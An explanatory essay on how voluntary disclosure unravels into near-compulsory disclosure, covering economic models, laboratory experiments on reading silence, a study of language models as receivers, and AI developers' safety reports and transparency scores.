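# When voluntary disclosure and monitoring in AI stop being voluntary

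## How voluntary disclosure can become compulsory without a law

Unraveling is a chain of disclosures that ends with almost everyone revealing what they know, although no rule requires it. Those with the best news reveal it first. The group that stays silent then has worse news on average than before, and others treat its members accordingly. The best of them now gain by disclosing too, which lowers the average again, and this repeats until only those with the worst news stay silent. Economists worked out the argument around 1980 for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do, and legal scholars later applied it to individuals and their personal data. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), where developers publish safety test results, employers record staff at their computers, and people give AI assistants their messages and files. Even where no rule requires these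 practices, how voluntary they are depends on what happens to those who decline.

Models of disclosure have a sender, who holds information and decides whether to disclose it, and a receiver, who acts on the disclosure or the silence. The two could be a seller and a customer, or a job applicant and an employer. The models concern verifiable disclosure, which the sender can withhold but cannot fake. For example, a diamond seller may decline to state a stone's weight, but a buyer with a scale will catch a false figure.

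### The argument step by step

Suppose many senders each have something to sell, and its quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Each sender knows the quality and can prove it for free. Receivers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, given what they have seen, and senders want the highest price they can get.

Suppose that at first nobody discloses. Receivers cannot tell senders apart, so they pay everyone the average, 50, which economists call pooling. A sender of quality 80 would get 30 more by proving its quality. Everyone else above 50 would also gain from disclosing, so they all disclose.

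The silent senders now range from 0 to 50, and receivers who understand this pay them 25, so everyone between 25 and 50 does better by disclosing. Once they disclose, the payment for silence falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and after six rounds of disclosure it is less than 1. The only stable outcome is that no sender above 0 stays silent. Suppose the highest sender still silent is T. The silent senders then range from 0 to T and are paid their average, T/2. Sender T stays silent only if T/2 is at least T, which is true only when T is 0.

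Disclosure by a small group can lead others to disclose. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, Smith uses an example in which students' grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0 and only those at 3.8 or above disclose at first. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by showing their grades. Once they do, the silent average falls to 2.45, and the process continues down the grade range.

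Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used an example very close to the 0-to-100 one. A seller offers a box that can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. If the seller gives no number, a buyer can reasonably conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could truthfully have promised at least three. By the same reasoning, buyers take a promise of at least six apples to mean exactly six. The seller expects buyers to assume the worst quality consistent with what they have been told, and so tells them everything.

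Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but misreport none. The buyer in this model chooses how much to buy, and adopts what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" towards anything the salesman leaves out. (There is also a solution in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore makes only empty ones. Milgrom set it aside, because a buyer would hardly ignore precise and relevant information once it was on the table.)

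Milgrom's proof applies to the example. No sender can end up with less than their quality is worth, because they could prove their quality and collect that amount. Receivers pay the quality they expect, so their payments average 50, which is also the average quality. Since the averages match and no sender gets less than their quality is worth, none can get more, and a sender cannot hide their quality by staying silent.

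The rounds in this story are steps of reasoning and need not take any time. Grossman stressed that buyers need no past experience with the seller and that the argument applies even to a monopolist, because buyers can infer low quality from silence when a better seller would have spoken up. So when a practice spreads slowly from one firm to the next, the spread alone does not show whether the cause is unraveling or imitation.

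Unraveling also does not make senders richer as a group. They receive 50 on average whether all stay silent or all disclose, because the gains of those above 50 equal the losses of those below 50.

### When disclosure costs something

The result needs several conditions. Receivers must know that the sender has the information. Disclosure must be free and impossible to fake. Receivers must be sceptical of silence, and senders must want to look good to them. Relaxing these conditions one at a time shows how much the result depends on each.

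Grossman warned that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly. The standard treatment is Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which a manager decides whether to release information that will move the firm's price. A disclosure cost is anything the sender loses by disclosing, such as the expense of having an outsider verify the information or the help it gives a competitor. Distribution costs little now that nobody has to print and mail a report, so the help to a competitor is often the more plausible cost.

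Let disclosure cost 10 in the example. While silence brings 50, a sender discloses only if quality minus 10 exceeds 50, so those above 60 disclose. The silent group then averages 30, and everyone above 40 discloses. The silent average falls to 20 and the cut-off to 30, then to 25, then to 22.5. This time the chain stops short of the bottom. Smith gives the condition for the stopping point, the disclosure threshold T above which senders disclose and below which they stay silent:

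T − cost = average quality of those below T

If quality is spread evenly from 0, the right-hand side is T/2, so T − 10 = T/2 and T = 20. A sender with quality 20 gets 10 whether it discloses and bears the disclosure cost or stays silent among senders who average 10. Senders below 20, the bottom fifth, stay silent.

In this example the threshold is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 it reaches 100 and nobody discloses. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, states Verrecchia's general finding that a higher fixed cost means a higher threshold. Zhu adds, in lecture slides on the 1983 paper, that the cost may fall as information ages. The threshold would then fall too, which could help explain why firms report some things late.

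Disclosure costs also leave senders worse off as a group. Four fifths of them now pay 10 each to disclose, which averages 8 per sender. The average payment before costs is still 50, so senders net 42 on average, compared with 50 if they had all stayed silent. Smith concludes that a firm would prefer, if it could, to commit in advance never to disclose. Such a pact is hard to keep because once senders know their quality, everyone above 60 gains by breaking it, and the chain starts again.

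### When some senders have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the firm's earnings. In Dye's model, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

Suppose a quarter of senders have no evidence of their quality. It helps to count heads. Out of 400 senders, 100 have no evidence, and their quality averages 50 because the lack of evidence has nothing to do with quality. The other 300 have evidence, and those below some threshold T conceal it. That makes 3T concealers (300 times T/100) with an average quality of T/2. Receivers pay every silent sender the average of the mixed group, and the sender at the threshold must be indifferent between this payment and T:

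T = (100 × 50 + 3T × T/2) / (100 + 3T)

Multiplying out gives 3T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is 33.3. So 100 of the 300 senders with evidence conceal it, and together with the 100 who have none they make up half of all senders. Those without evidence average 50 and those who conceal it average 16.7, so the silent group as a whole averages 33.3, which matches the solution.

This benefits the concealers and hurts the senders who truly had nothing to show, who are worth 50 on average but receive 33.3. One can call this shortfall the penalty for silence, meaning how much worse receivers treat a silent party than they would if silence carried no information.

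Even a small share of senders who truly have no evidence lets many others withhold theirs. If p is the share of senders without evidence, the same algebra gives a total silent share equal to the square root of p. With p at a quarter, half are silent. With p at one in a hundred, one in ten are silent, and nine out of ten of those are withholding evidence. The exact formula assumes that quality is evenly spread, but Smith shows more generally that the threshold rises with the share of uninformed senders and always stays below the average quality.

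The problem arises whenever receivers do not know how much evidence there is, even if every sender has some. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades privately before it accepts outside money. Investors do not know when the private period began, so the manager can leave out the early weeks and show only the recent record. However long that record is, investors cannot rule out a worse stretch before it. Readers would have the same doubt about a company that publishes ten test results and cannot show that there was no eleventh. Milgrom recognized this limit in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), whose full-disclosure result assumes, in effect, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

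Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of many pieces of data. The salesman then reports as many as the buyer can absorb, choosing the most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

Whether a disclosure cost or missing evidence better explains a company's silence depends partly on whether outsiders can tell that it has the information. Smith suggests that a disclosure cost is the more likely reason when managers clearly have the information, such as the profits of a division that their own accounts track. Dye's model, in which the evidence may be missing, fits drug trials better because outsiders cannot predict when the results will arrive.

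### When receivers are trusting, or proof is worthless

Grossman's customers have rational expectations, which means here that they work out who would choose to stay silent. Suppose that a quarter of receivers do no such thing. They see silence, think nothing of it and pay 50. The other three quarters reason correctly and pay the true average of the silent group, T/2. A sender who does not know which kind of receiver will turn up expects from silence a quarter of 50 plus three quarters of T/2, and at the threshold this must equal T:

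T = 12.5 + 0.375T

The threshold is 20. A fifth of senders stay silent and receive 20 on average, 50 from a trusting receiver and 10 from a sceptical one. Trusting receivers lose because they pay 50 for something worth 10 on average. We need experiments to find out how many receivers are trusting, but in the model a few of them raise the threshold less than a few senders without evidence do. The threshold is about 1 if one receiver in a hundred is trusting, and about 9 if one sender in a hundred lacks evidence.

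If anyone can freely fake evidence, the chain never starts. Every sender claims 100, receivers learn nothing, and everybody gets 50. Grossman thought that a warranty could sometimes substitute for proof. A seller who cannot prove that a car is well built can still promise to pay if it breaks down. Buyers then suspect a seller who offers less than a full warranty, as they would otherwise suspect one who stayed silent.

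The remaining condition is that senders want to look good. Suppose a quarter of them do not care what receivers think and never disclose. As Smith notes, this is equivalent to Dye's model, so the threshold is again 33.3, and senders with something to hide can stay silent alongside the indifferent ones. A sender may also face two audiences. News of strong demand for a product raises a firm's share price, but it can also draw new competitors into the market. Reviewing this literature, Smith finds that unraveling still occurs when good news discourages rivals but tends to break down when it encourages them.

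The variations compare as follows.

| Condition | Disclosure threshold | Share of senders silent | Average payment for silence | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 0 | almost none | 0 | 50 |
| Disclosure costs 10 | 20 | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| A quarter of senders have no evidence | 33.3 | 50% | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| A quarter of receivers are trusting | 20 | 20% | 20 | 30 |
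| Anyone can fake evidence | none | nobody discloses credibly | 50 | 0 |

The second and fourth rows have the same threshold and the same number of silent senders, but those senders do twice as well in the fourth. An observer who only counts how many disclose could not tell the two cases apart or know how much silence hurts those who choose it.

### Costs that receivers cannot see

Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, surveyed two decades of this research and found no unifying theory, only a collection of stylised models that each dealt with a small piece of the problem. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, bring several of the pieces together. Their senders have a quality x and also a disclosure cost c, and receivers know neither. A sender discloses if x minus c is at least the payment for silence, P. Receivers in turn set P at the average quality of the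 senders who would stay silent at that payment:

P = average of x among senders with x < P + c

Verrecchia's model is the case where c is the same for everyone. Dye's is the case where c is either zero or infinite, since a sender with no evidence is like one whose disclosure cost is infinite. When c is 10 for everyone, the equation gives a payment for silence of 10, as before. When c is zero for three quarters of senders and infinite for the rest, the payment is 33.3.

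The equation also applies to mixed cases, which are probably closer to most real ones. Suppose a quarter of senders have no evidence and the rest can disclose at a cost of 10. The threshold rises to about 44, and 58% of senders are silent. A silent sender now receives about 34, hardly more than in Dye's case without the cost. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that more senders disclose when uncertainty about quality is greater relative to the cost. For example, if every sender has evidence and can disclose at a cost of 10, but quality runs from 0 to 200, the threshold remains 20 and only a tenth of senders fall below it.

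Bertomeu and colleagues' more surprising claim is that a positive cost need not stop unraveling, though many economists had written as if it must. They show that full disclosure is a possible outcome exactly when no sender's cost exceeds their value, counting the worst possible quality as zero. A fixed cost of 10 fails this test in the running example, because a sender of quality 5 would have to spend 10 to prove it. But suppose the cost is a tenth of quality, so that a sender of 80 pays 8 and a sender of 5 pays 0.5. The threshold condition becomes 0.9T = T/2, which only T = 0 satisfies, so everyone discloses and everyone above 0 pays to do so. When quality is evenly spread, any proportional cost below one half also leads to full disclosure.

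Even a fixed cost can fail to protect silence if very bad outcomes are common enough. A threshold can hold only where the gap between the sender at the threshold and the average of those below it equals the cost. In the 0-to-100 example, this gap is T/2, which shrinks to zero near the bottom, so there is always a threshold where it equals a small cost. Bertomeu and colleagues contrast this with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides. In the standard Laplace distribution, the gap is never less than 1, because there is a long tail of much worse cases below even a very low threshold. A fixed cost under 1 therefore cannot sustain partial silence. In practice, silence is hardest to maintain where the hidden news could be disastrous.

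Full disclosure can also arise in a third way, if senders can publicly spend money on a verification that they know will fail. In the fixed-cost example, a sender of quality 5 spends 5, receivers infer from the spending that the quality is 5 and pay 5, and the sender ends with nothing. Proper verification would have left that sender with a loss of 5. A sender of quality 15 pays the full 10, proves the quality, receives 15 and keeps 5. Receivers learn every sender's quality, but senders below 10 end with nothing. The authors doubt that senders would settle on this arrangement.

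That doubt applies more widely, because the same costs can often support both full disclosure and partial silence. To select between these outcomes, Bertomeu and colleagues suppose that silent senders can propose a more favourable reading of their silence, then check whether exactly the senders who gain from that reading would adopt it. This test rules out full disclosure wherever partial silence is possible. So their result shows that not every cost prevents full disclosure, but it gives little reason to expect full disclosure where a stable group could stay silent.

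It also doesn't help in every model. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) studies senders who can pay to certify how recent their information is. In its model, information can get arbitrarily old, and the value of being slightly fresher shrinks towards zero as it ages. Even a tiny fee eventually exceeds the gain, so any positive certification cost rules out full disclosure. In both papers, the outcome depends on how the cost compares with the gain for the senders near the bottom.

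Bertomeu and colleagues also estimate their model on 19,060 yearly observations of firms whose managers could issue a forecast of earnings per share. Managers often forecast bad news, which they would not do if there were a single fixed threshold for disclosure. The average estimated disclosure cost is 1.77, with a standard deviation of 4.04, both measured in standard deviations of the firms' earnings surprises. Since the model assumes that costs follow a normal curve, these figures imply that about a third of the costs are negative, meaning that disclosure benefits the firm apart from any effect on its price. The estimated penalty for silence is only 0.11 on the same scale. Investors in this market appear to treat silence as slightly bad news, whereas the buyers in Grossman's apple box example assume the worst. The estimates depend on the assumption that a firm's costs are unrelated to its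 news. Bertomeu and colleagues show that without this assumption, the data are consistent with a range of different costs.

### Four pressures that look alike

People may disclose for reasons unrelated to unraveling. In the random-cost model, nearly all of these reasons can go into the cost term. A benefit from disclosing, or a fine for not disclosing, is a negative cost, and a legal duty is a cost of minus infinity. This simplifies the algebra, but we have to separate the reasons again to know whether a person or firm still has a real option not to disclose, meaning that any penalty for silence is too small to determine their choice.

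Only adverse inference drives unraveling in the strict sense. Receivers treat silence as evidence that the hidden information is bad, so the penalty for silence depends on what they believe. If they learned that a sender had stayed silent by accident, they would go back to paying 50. The penalty also depends on what other senders do. In the basic example, it is zero before anyone discloses, 25 after the first round, and 37.5 after the second, and it approaches 50 at the end.

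A receiver can also pay for disclosure. Suppose receivers draw no conclusion from silence and still pay silent senders 50, but add 15 to what they pay anyone who discloses. Senders between 35 and 50, who would otherwise have stayed silent, now disclose for the extra money. A service that depends on the data can create a similar incentive. Someone who refuses to share their location with a navigation app gets no directions, though nobody thinks worse of them for refusing. This kind of pressure need not grow as more people accept the offer, but it can set off adverse inference if those who accept are mostly the better risks. It can also bring in senders who would remain silent after unraveling. Where disclosure costs 10, a reward of 15 leaves a net gain of 5, so the bottom fifth no longer has a reason to stay silent.

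Bargaining power can also make disclosure compulsory, because a receiver whom the sender cannot easily do without may refuse to deal with anyone who stays silent. An employer who tells staff to accept recording or leave need not infer anything about a worker who objects. Leaving may do little harm to a worker with an equally good offer elsewhere, but it may be ruinous for one with no other offer. In the 0-to-100 example, if every sender can walk away to something worth 40, those below 40 do so and reveal nothing. If senders have no alternative, they all disclose, even if the receiver has no opinion about silent people.

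Each of these three can produce a de facto mandate, a disclosure that no law requires but that is too damaging to refuse. They call for different remedies. Forbidding receivers to ask restrains an employer who makes disclosure a condition of the job, but it doesn't prevent unraveling, because Grossman's seller announces the number of apples without being asked. Protecting silence against adverse inference requires something else, such as enough innocent reasons for silence that receivers can't assume the worst, or a rule that stops receivers from acting on what senders volunteer.

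The fourth pressure is a legal mandate, which is a disclosure that a statute or regulation requires. Legislators often write one for a practice that most of an industry already follows. If unraveling were complete, such a law would change little. Where it is incomplete, the law forces the remaining senders to disclose. In the example with a cost of 10, these are the bottom fifth, whose average quality is 10. They each received 10 when they stayed silent, and under the mandate they net 0 on average after paying for disclosure. The legislator may want this result, since receivers now learn which senders are worst. The mandate also takes away everyone else's freedom to stop disclosing, and it penalizes silence regardless of what receivers believe.

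Grossman used the theorem to argue against disclosure laws. If disclosure costs nothing, sellers will disclose anyway, and a broad duty to reveal every material fact may lead them to overwhelm buyers with irrelevant detail for fear of lawsuits. Grossman acknowledged two limits to the argument. It presupposes a law against lying or some other means of verification, so even the purest case of unraveling depends on some enforcement. It also works best when buyers know what to ask. A house can have so many possible defects that a buyer has no idea which to ask about, and requiring the seller to disclose the known ones may then be cheaper than a long list of assurances. When disclosure is costly, Grossman advised treating the conclusion against disclosure laws with "extreme caution".

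## Laboratory experiments on whether silence is read as bad news

Unraveling requires receivers to treat silence as sufficiently bad news. Market data rarely show whether they do, because a silent firm may face a disclosure cost or have no evidence to disclose. In a laboratory, experimenters can rule out both explanations by giving every sender evidence, making disclosure free and telling all participants so. If some senders still stay silent, the likely reason is how they expect receivers to interpret their silence.

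### A guessing game with five numbers

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran this test at Harvard Business School with 324 people, mostly undergraduates. Subjects played 45 rounds in pairs that changed from round to round. In each round, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to one player, the sender, who could report it or skip. The sender could not lie or give a range. The other player, the receiver, saw either the number or a blank, knew that a blank meant the sender had chosen to skip, and guessed the number in steps of one half.

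Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for high ones, whatever the true number was:

receiver's payoff = 110 − 20 × (distance between guess and number)^1.4

sender's payoff = 110 − 20 × (5 − guess)^1.4

The sender earned 110 units if the receiver guessed 5, earned about 57 if the guess was 3, and lost 29 if it was 1. Subjects could look up these payoffs in a table, and they earned $26.60 on average. As with Grossman's box of apples, the theory predicts that every sender with a number above 1 reports it and that receivers who see a blank guess 1.

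Jin and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment. In one, 114 subjects kept the same role throughout and learned nothing about the results between rounds. In another, 120 subjects switched roles at random, also without feedback. In the third, 90 subjects switched roles and learned the true number and their own payoff after every round.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
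|---|---|---|---|
| Senders reporting a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders reporting a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders reporting a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders reporting a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders reporting a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |

Senders with high numbers nearly always reported them, as the theory predicts. But without feedback, more than half of those with a 2 stayed silent, which was sensible because receivers who saw no report guessed above 2 on average. The senders seem to have understood this. When the experimenters asked them afterwards what receivers had guessed after silence, senders in the fixed-role version said 2.27 on average, which almost exactly matched the receivers' actual average guess.

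The receivers made the mistake, because they treated silence as bad news but underestimated how bad it was. If silence carried no information, the best guess would be 3, so a guess of 2.24 amounts to a penalty for silence of 0.76. The numbers that senders actually withheld justified a penalty of 1.27. In both versions without feedback, receivers applied about 60% of the justified penalty.

This average combines two kinds of people. When Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each receiver was, they found that most either judged silence about correctly or read almost nothing into it. This resembles the mixture of sceptical and trusting receivers in the earlier 0-to-100 example. Receivers also underestimated how often senders reported middling numbers. In the fixed-role version, they thought that 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, but 42% had.

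Confusion and kindness explain only part of the error. Some receivers guessed wrongly even when the number was on their screen, and Jin and colleagues used those rounds to estimate how common each cause was. Random guessing accounted for 5% to 11% of choices, and concern for the sender's earnings for about 4%. In a further check, reported in the paper's online appendix, 26 subjects guessed again with no sender who could gain or lose. Their guesses should have fallen if kindness had been raising them, but they rose by 0.2. The rise could be chance, but if anything it suggests that some receivers had been punishing silent senders out of annoyance.

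### What feedback changed

With feedback, the error almost disappeared. In the first 15 rounds, receivers guessed 2.19 after silence, when the true average was 1.90. In the last 15, they guessed 1.50, when it was 1.46. By then they were applying 98% of the warranted penalty. Senders responded, and the share reporting a 2 rose by about 0.7 percentage points more per round than in the fixed-role version without feedback. Unraveling was still incomplete, since a true average of 1.46 means that some senders with numbers above 1 stayed silent.

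Practice alone did not have this effect. In the fixed-role version without feedback, receivers overestimated the hidden number by 0.51 in the first 15 rounds and by 0.59 in the last 15. Their guesses fell slightly, but so did the hidden numbers. Switching roles did not help much either, although it let receivers experience why a sender might withhold a number.

After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed the 210 subjects in the two versions with changing roles how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number. Subjects could have used this to work out the average number behind a blank, but their guesses over the next five rounds did not fall. Prompt feedback on their own mistakes did help. Receivers who had guessed too high lowered their next guess after silence by about 0.6 if they had feedback, compared with 0.2 in the fixed-role version without it.

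### Workers who can prove their health

Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015), in *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling*, tested whether senders can follow the chain of reasoning when receivers make no mistakes. Their 204 subjects played workers in fixed groups of six for 15 rounds. Each worker in a group had a different productivity, which changed at random every round, and all six decided at the same time whether to prove it at a cost of 100. Those who did received their productivity minus 100. A formula took the employer's place and paid each silent worker the average productivity of everyone in the group who had stayed silent.

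The groups rotated through three markets with different sets of productivities. In market B these were 200, 448, 510, 551, 582 and 607. If everyone is silent, each worker receives 483. The best worker does better by disclosing, which leaves 507 after the cost. Silent workers then receive 458, so the worker at 582 discloses to get 482. The workers at 551, 510 and 448 follow in turn, each gaining about 24 as the first two did, until only the worker at 200 is silent. In market A, with productivities of 200, 210, 230, 260, 300 and 600, only the best worker should disclose. Silent workers then receive 240, and the next best would have only 200 after paying to disclose. In market C, where productivities are evenly spaced from 200 to 600, the top three should disclose.

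Benndorf and colleagues also varied the wording. For 138 subjects, the instructions described a labour market, called productivity the worker's state of health, and offered a health certificate for sale. The other 66 saw only a number and a choice between yes and no. The payoffs were the same. Benndorf, in *Privacy and Economics*, a dissertation that includes the study, gives these disclosure rates:

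| Market | Predicted | Health wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 18.8% | 17.6% |
| B | 83.3% | 53.0% | 61.8% |
| C | 50.0% | 36.1% | 44.8% |
| All three | 50.0% | 36.0% | 41.4% |

The theory ranks the markets correctly but predicts too much disclosure where the chain is long. Most of the shortfall came from workers near the end of the chain. In market B with the health wording, 85% of the best workers disclosed, compared with 65% of those at 551 and 32% of those at 448. Benndorf and colleagues attribute this decline to the amount of reasoning required. The best worker only has to compare 507 with 483, while the worker at 448 has to foresee that four others will disclose, each because the one before does. Workers rarely disclosed when the theory predicted they would not.

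Workers who would have gained by disclosing stayed silent 34% of the time under the health wording, compared with 21% under the neutral wording. The "state of health" was a random number, so the wording alone produced this difference. Benndorf and colleagues take this as a sign that people value privacy for its own sake, which in the model would act as an additional disclosure cost. The two versions also differed in whether they mentioned a labour market, so the effect may not be due to the mention of health alone.

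Some people will not disclose at any price offered. In a separate experiment by Benndorf and Normann, subjects could sell personal information, such as contact details, to a large German company. About one in six persistently refused, some turning down as much as €50. If a sixth of senders never disclose, for reasons unrelated to their quality, and quality is evenly spread, Dye's model implies that about 41% of all senders stay silent.

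### When people play the employer

In a later experiment, Benndorf replaced the formula with people acting as employers. Two employers bid for each worker over 18 rounds, and everyone saw a summary of their own group's results after each round. Employers interpreted silence roughly correctly. The bids that silent workers accepted were close to those workers' true average productivity, leaving the employer a profit of about 7 units. These employers had feedback, so the result fits what Jin and colleagues found.

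However, employers underpaid workers who disclosed. They knew exactly what such a worker was worth, but the winning bid still left them a profit of about 68 units. This underpayment added to the official cost of disclosing, and workers of low productivity disclosed less often than when the formula set their pay. Even when the official cost was only 1 unit, 65% disclosed, compared with the 83% the theory predicted. At a cost of 100, 34% disclosed, compared with a predicted 50%. Benndorf ran only three sessions at each cost, so the evidence for this comparison is limited.

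Competition between receivers can also reduce the penalty for silence. Workers usually take the higher of two bids, so the more trusting employer tends to set the wage. Benndorf notes that in an older auction experiment with four bidders, by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, buyers paid too much for goods whose quality the seller had withheld. With more bidders, it is more likely that at least one is too optimistic.

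### Language models as receivers

Companies have begun using language models to screen job applications and insurance claims, where an applicant's omissions may matter as much as the claims. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had five models from 2025 play sender and receiver in simulated job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings. The sender was given 12 or 24 attributes and incurred a small penalty for each one it mentioned. The receiver could check some of the claims and then had to estimate every attribute, including the omitted ones. Mahmud and colleagues measured how far below the prior average the receiver estimated the omitted attributes, so a score of zero means silence made no difference.

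In the games with 12 attributes, the five models scored between 0.03 and 0.10, a slight penalty for silence. In the games with 24, Kimi-K2-Thinking, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and GPT-4.1-mini scored within 0.02 of zero. Senders in the larger games left out at least half of what they knew, weighted by importance, so receivers had more reason to be suspicious. But some trust was reasonable, because a sender might omit an attribute to save the cost of mentioning it. Mahmud and colleagues did not calculate how large the penalty should have been.

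A further comparison, between one sender and one receiver, fits the theory less well. In the theory, silence counts against the sender because the sender could have offered proof. But the receiver, GPT-5-mini, was more pessimistic about omissions when it could verify nothing than when it could verify everything the sender disclosed. The comparison is confounded because mentioning an attribute was also free in the unverifiable version, which removed one innocent reason for leaving it out.

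In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models act as a court in historical criminal trials. Without special instructions, the larger models revised their beliefs roughly as probability theory prescribes. But the court eventually saw all the evidence, so the experiment did not test how models treat silence. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested people and language models in the same disclosure game, so it remains unknown which of them penalizes silence more consistently.

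### What to expect outside the laboratory

These results suggest that unraveling goes further and faster where receivers see many cases and soon learn how each one turned out. Jin and colleagues give the example of a cereal, whose crunchiness buyers can judge at every breakfast. Diners, however, seldom find out how clean a restaurant's kitchen was, and few people buy enough houses to learn from their mistakes. A car insurer can learn from experience because it has thousands of policies and a claims record for each. This is harder for a company choosing an AI developer, which has only a few developers to compare and may never learn what an unpublished safety test would have shown.

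Expert receivers should be more sceptical than students for the same reason, if their expertise comes from this kind of feedback. Neither research team compared experts with novices, so this is an extrapolation. The statistics did not change anyone's guesses, which suggests that general warnings about silent firms may also do little for inexperienced buyers.

Outside the laboratory, however, feedback is often one-sided. Receivers in the experiments learned every number that senders withheld, but an employer who turns away every applicant without a certificate never finds out how well they would have worked. Receivers can see the losses from trusting a silent party too much, but may not see the losses from being too suspicious. Experience could therefore lead them to penalize silence more than the silent group deserves.

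The subjects were largely students playing for small sums, so the results may not tell us much about firms or employers. In the fixed-role version, an exact guess was worth 44 cents to a receiver. Jin and colleagues had 57 of these receivers make one more guess for ten times as much, and they did about as badly as before, losing 9.3% of the best achievable payoff compared with 10.5% earlier. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation, although $4.40 is still far less than an employer or investor has at stake. The error also persisted in a version with ten numbers and, as Jin and colleagues report, among 212 subjects at New York University, but these were again largely students.

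There is also some evidence from real markets. Film studios sometimes keep a weak film from critics until it opens. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, whose work Jin and colleagues cite, found that audiences do not fully infer that such films tend to be worse. The studios had far more at stake than the students did, and they gained because audiences made the same mistake.

The objection is stronger when the receivers are professionals, but silence is no safer with them. Large employers and insurers keep records and can pay analysts to study them, so they are likely to judge silence more harshly than students who got no feedback. Disclosure may also be easier to reason about outside the laboratory. Benndorf and colleagues point out that their workers decided simultaneously and so had to predict what the others would do. When people decide one after another, the worker at 448 can see that the better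 workers have already disclosed and that silence now pays 324. Disclosing pays 348, and the worker needs only one step of reasoning, instead of five, to see that it pays more.

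## AI developers' safety frameworks and model reports: from pledge to statute

Companies that build the largest AI models publish two main safety documents. A safety framework sets out which dangers the company will test for, which results would concern it, and how it would respond. A model report, often called a system card, gives the test results for a particular model. Both were voluntary at first, but between September 2025 and July 2026, three American states enacted laws requiring versions of both from the largest developers. The European Union has its own rules.

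If unraveling explained this, the laws would have come last, after silence had become too expensive for almost everyone. The record only partly fits.

### Pledges to governments

OpenAI published a system card with its GPT-4 model in March 2023. Anthropic published a safety framework that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The companies may have been imitating one another, but governments were also asking for such documents.

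In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, report publicly on what the models could and could not do, and protect their weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone could use to run a copy). Others joined later, making 16 in all. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compares nine sets of rules, counts 20 signatories and suggests that the text came out of weeks of negotiation with the companies.

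Nobody could fine a company for breaking either promise, and compliance was uneven. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that 11 of the 16 White House signatories had published nothing about how they protected their weights by the end of 2024.

### Testing the prediction against the Transparency Index

The Index is the best available measure of what AI companies disclose. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 concern what went into the company's main model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks; and 36 concern the model's use after release. The score counts disclosures, whether the information disclosed is good or bad.

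If unraveling were under way, disclosure by the most open companies should lead the rest to disclose more. The Index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but fell to 40.69 in the December 2025 edition. In that edition, IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

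Even the earlier rise is weak evidence of unraveling, because much of it came from a direct request. In 2023 the researchers searched for information that companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

The later fall is also smaller than it looks, because the researchers scored different companies in the two years. The published scores allow a fairer comparison:

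| Companies | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies scored (14 in 2024, 13 in 2025) | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 |
| The seven of those nine that wrote their own reports both times | 56 | 54 |
| The five scored only in 2024 | 63 | |
| The four scored only in 2025 | | 22 |

About 11 points of the 17-point drop come from a change in which companies were scored. Five fairly open companies left and four secretive ones joined: xAI, Midjourney and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The nine returning companies lost 6 points on average. Two of them, Anthropic and Mistral, didn't write their own reports in 2025, so the researchers compiled them from public sources. Reports compiled this way score about half as much as companies' own, partly because companies can disclose information that isn't public. Among the seven companies that reported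 both times, the average fell by only 2 points.

That small figure combines large gains and losses. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. The other five lost 12 points on average, with OpenAI down 14 and Meta down 29.

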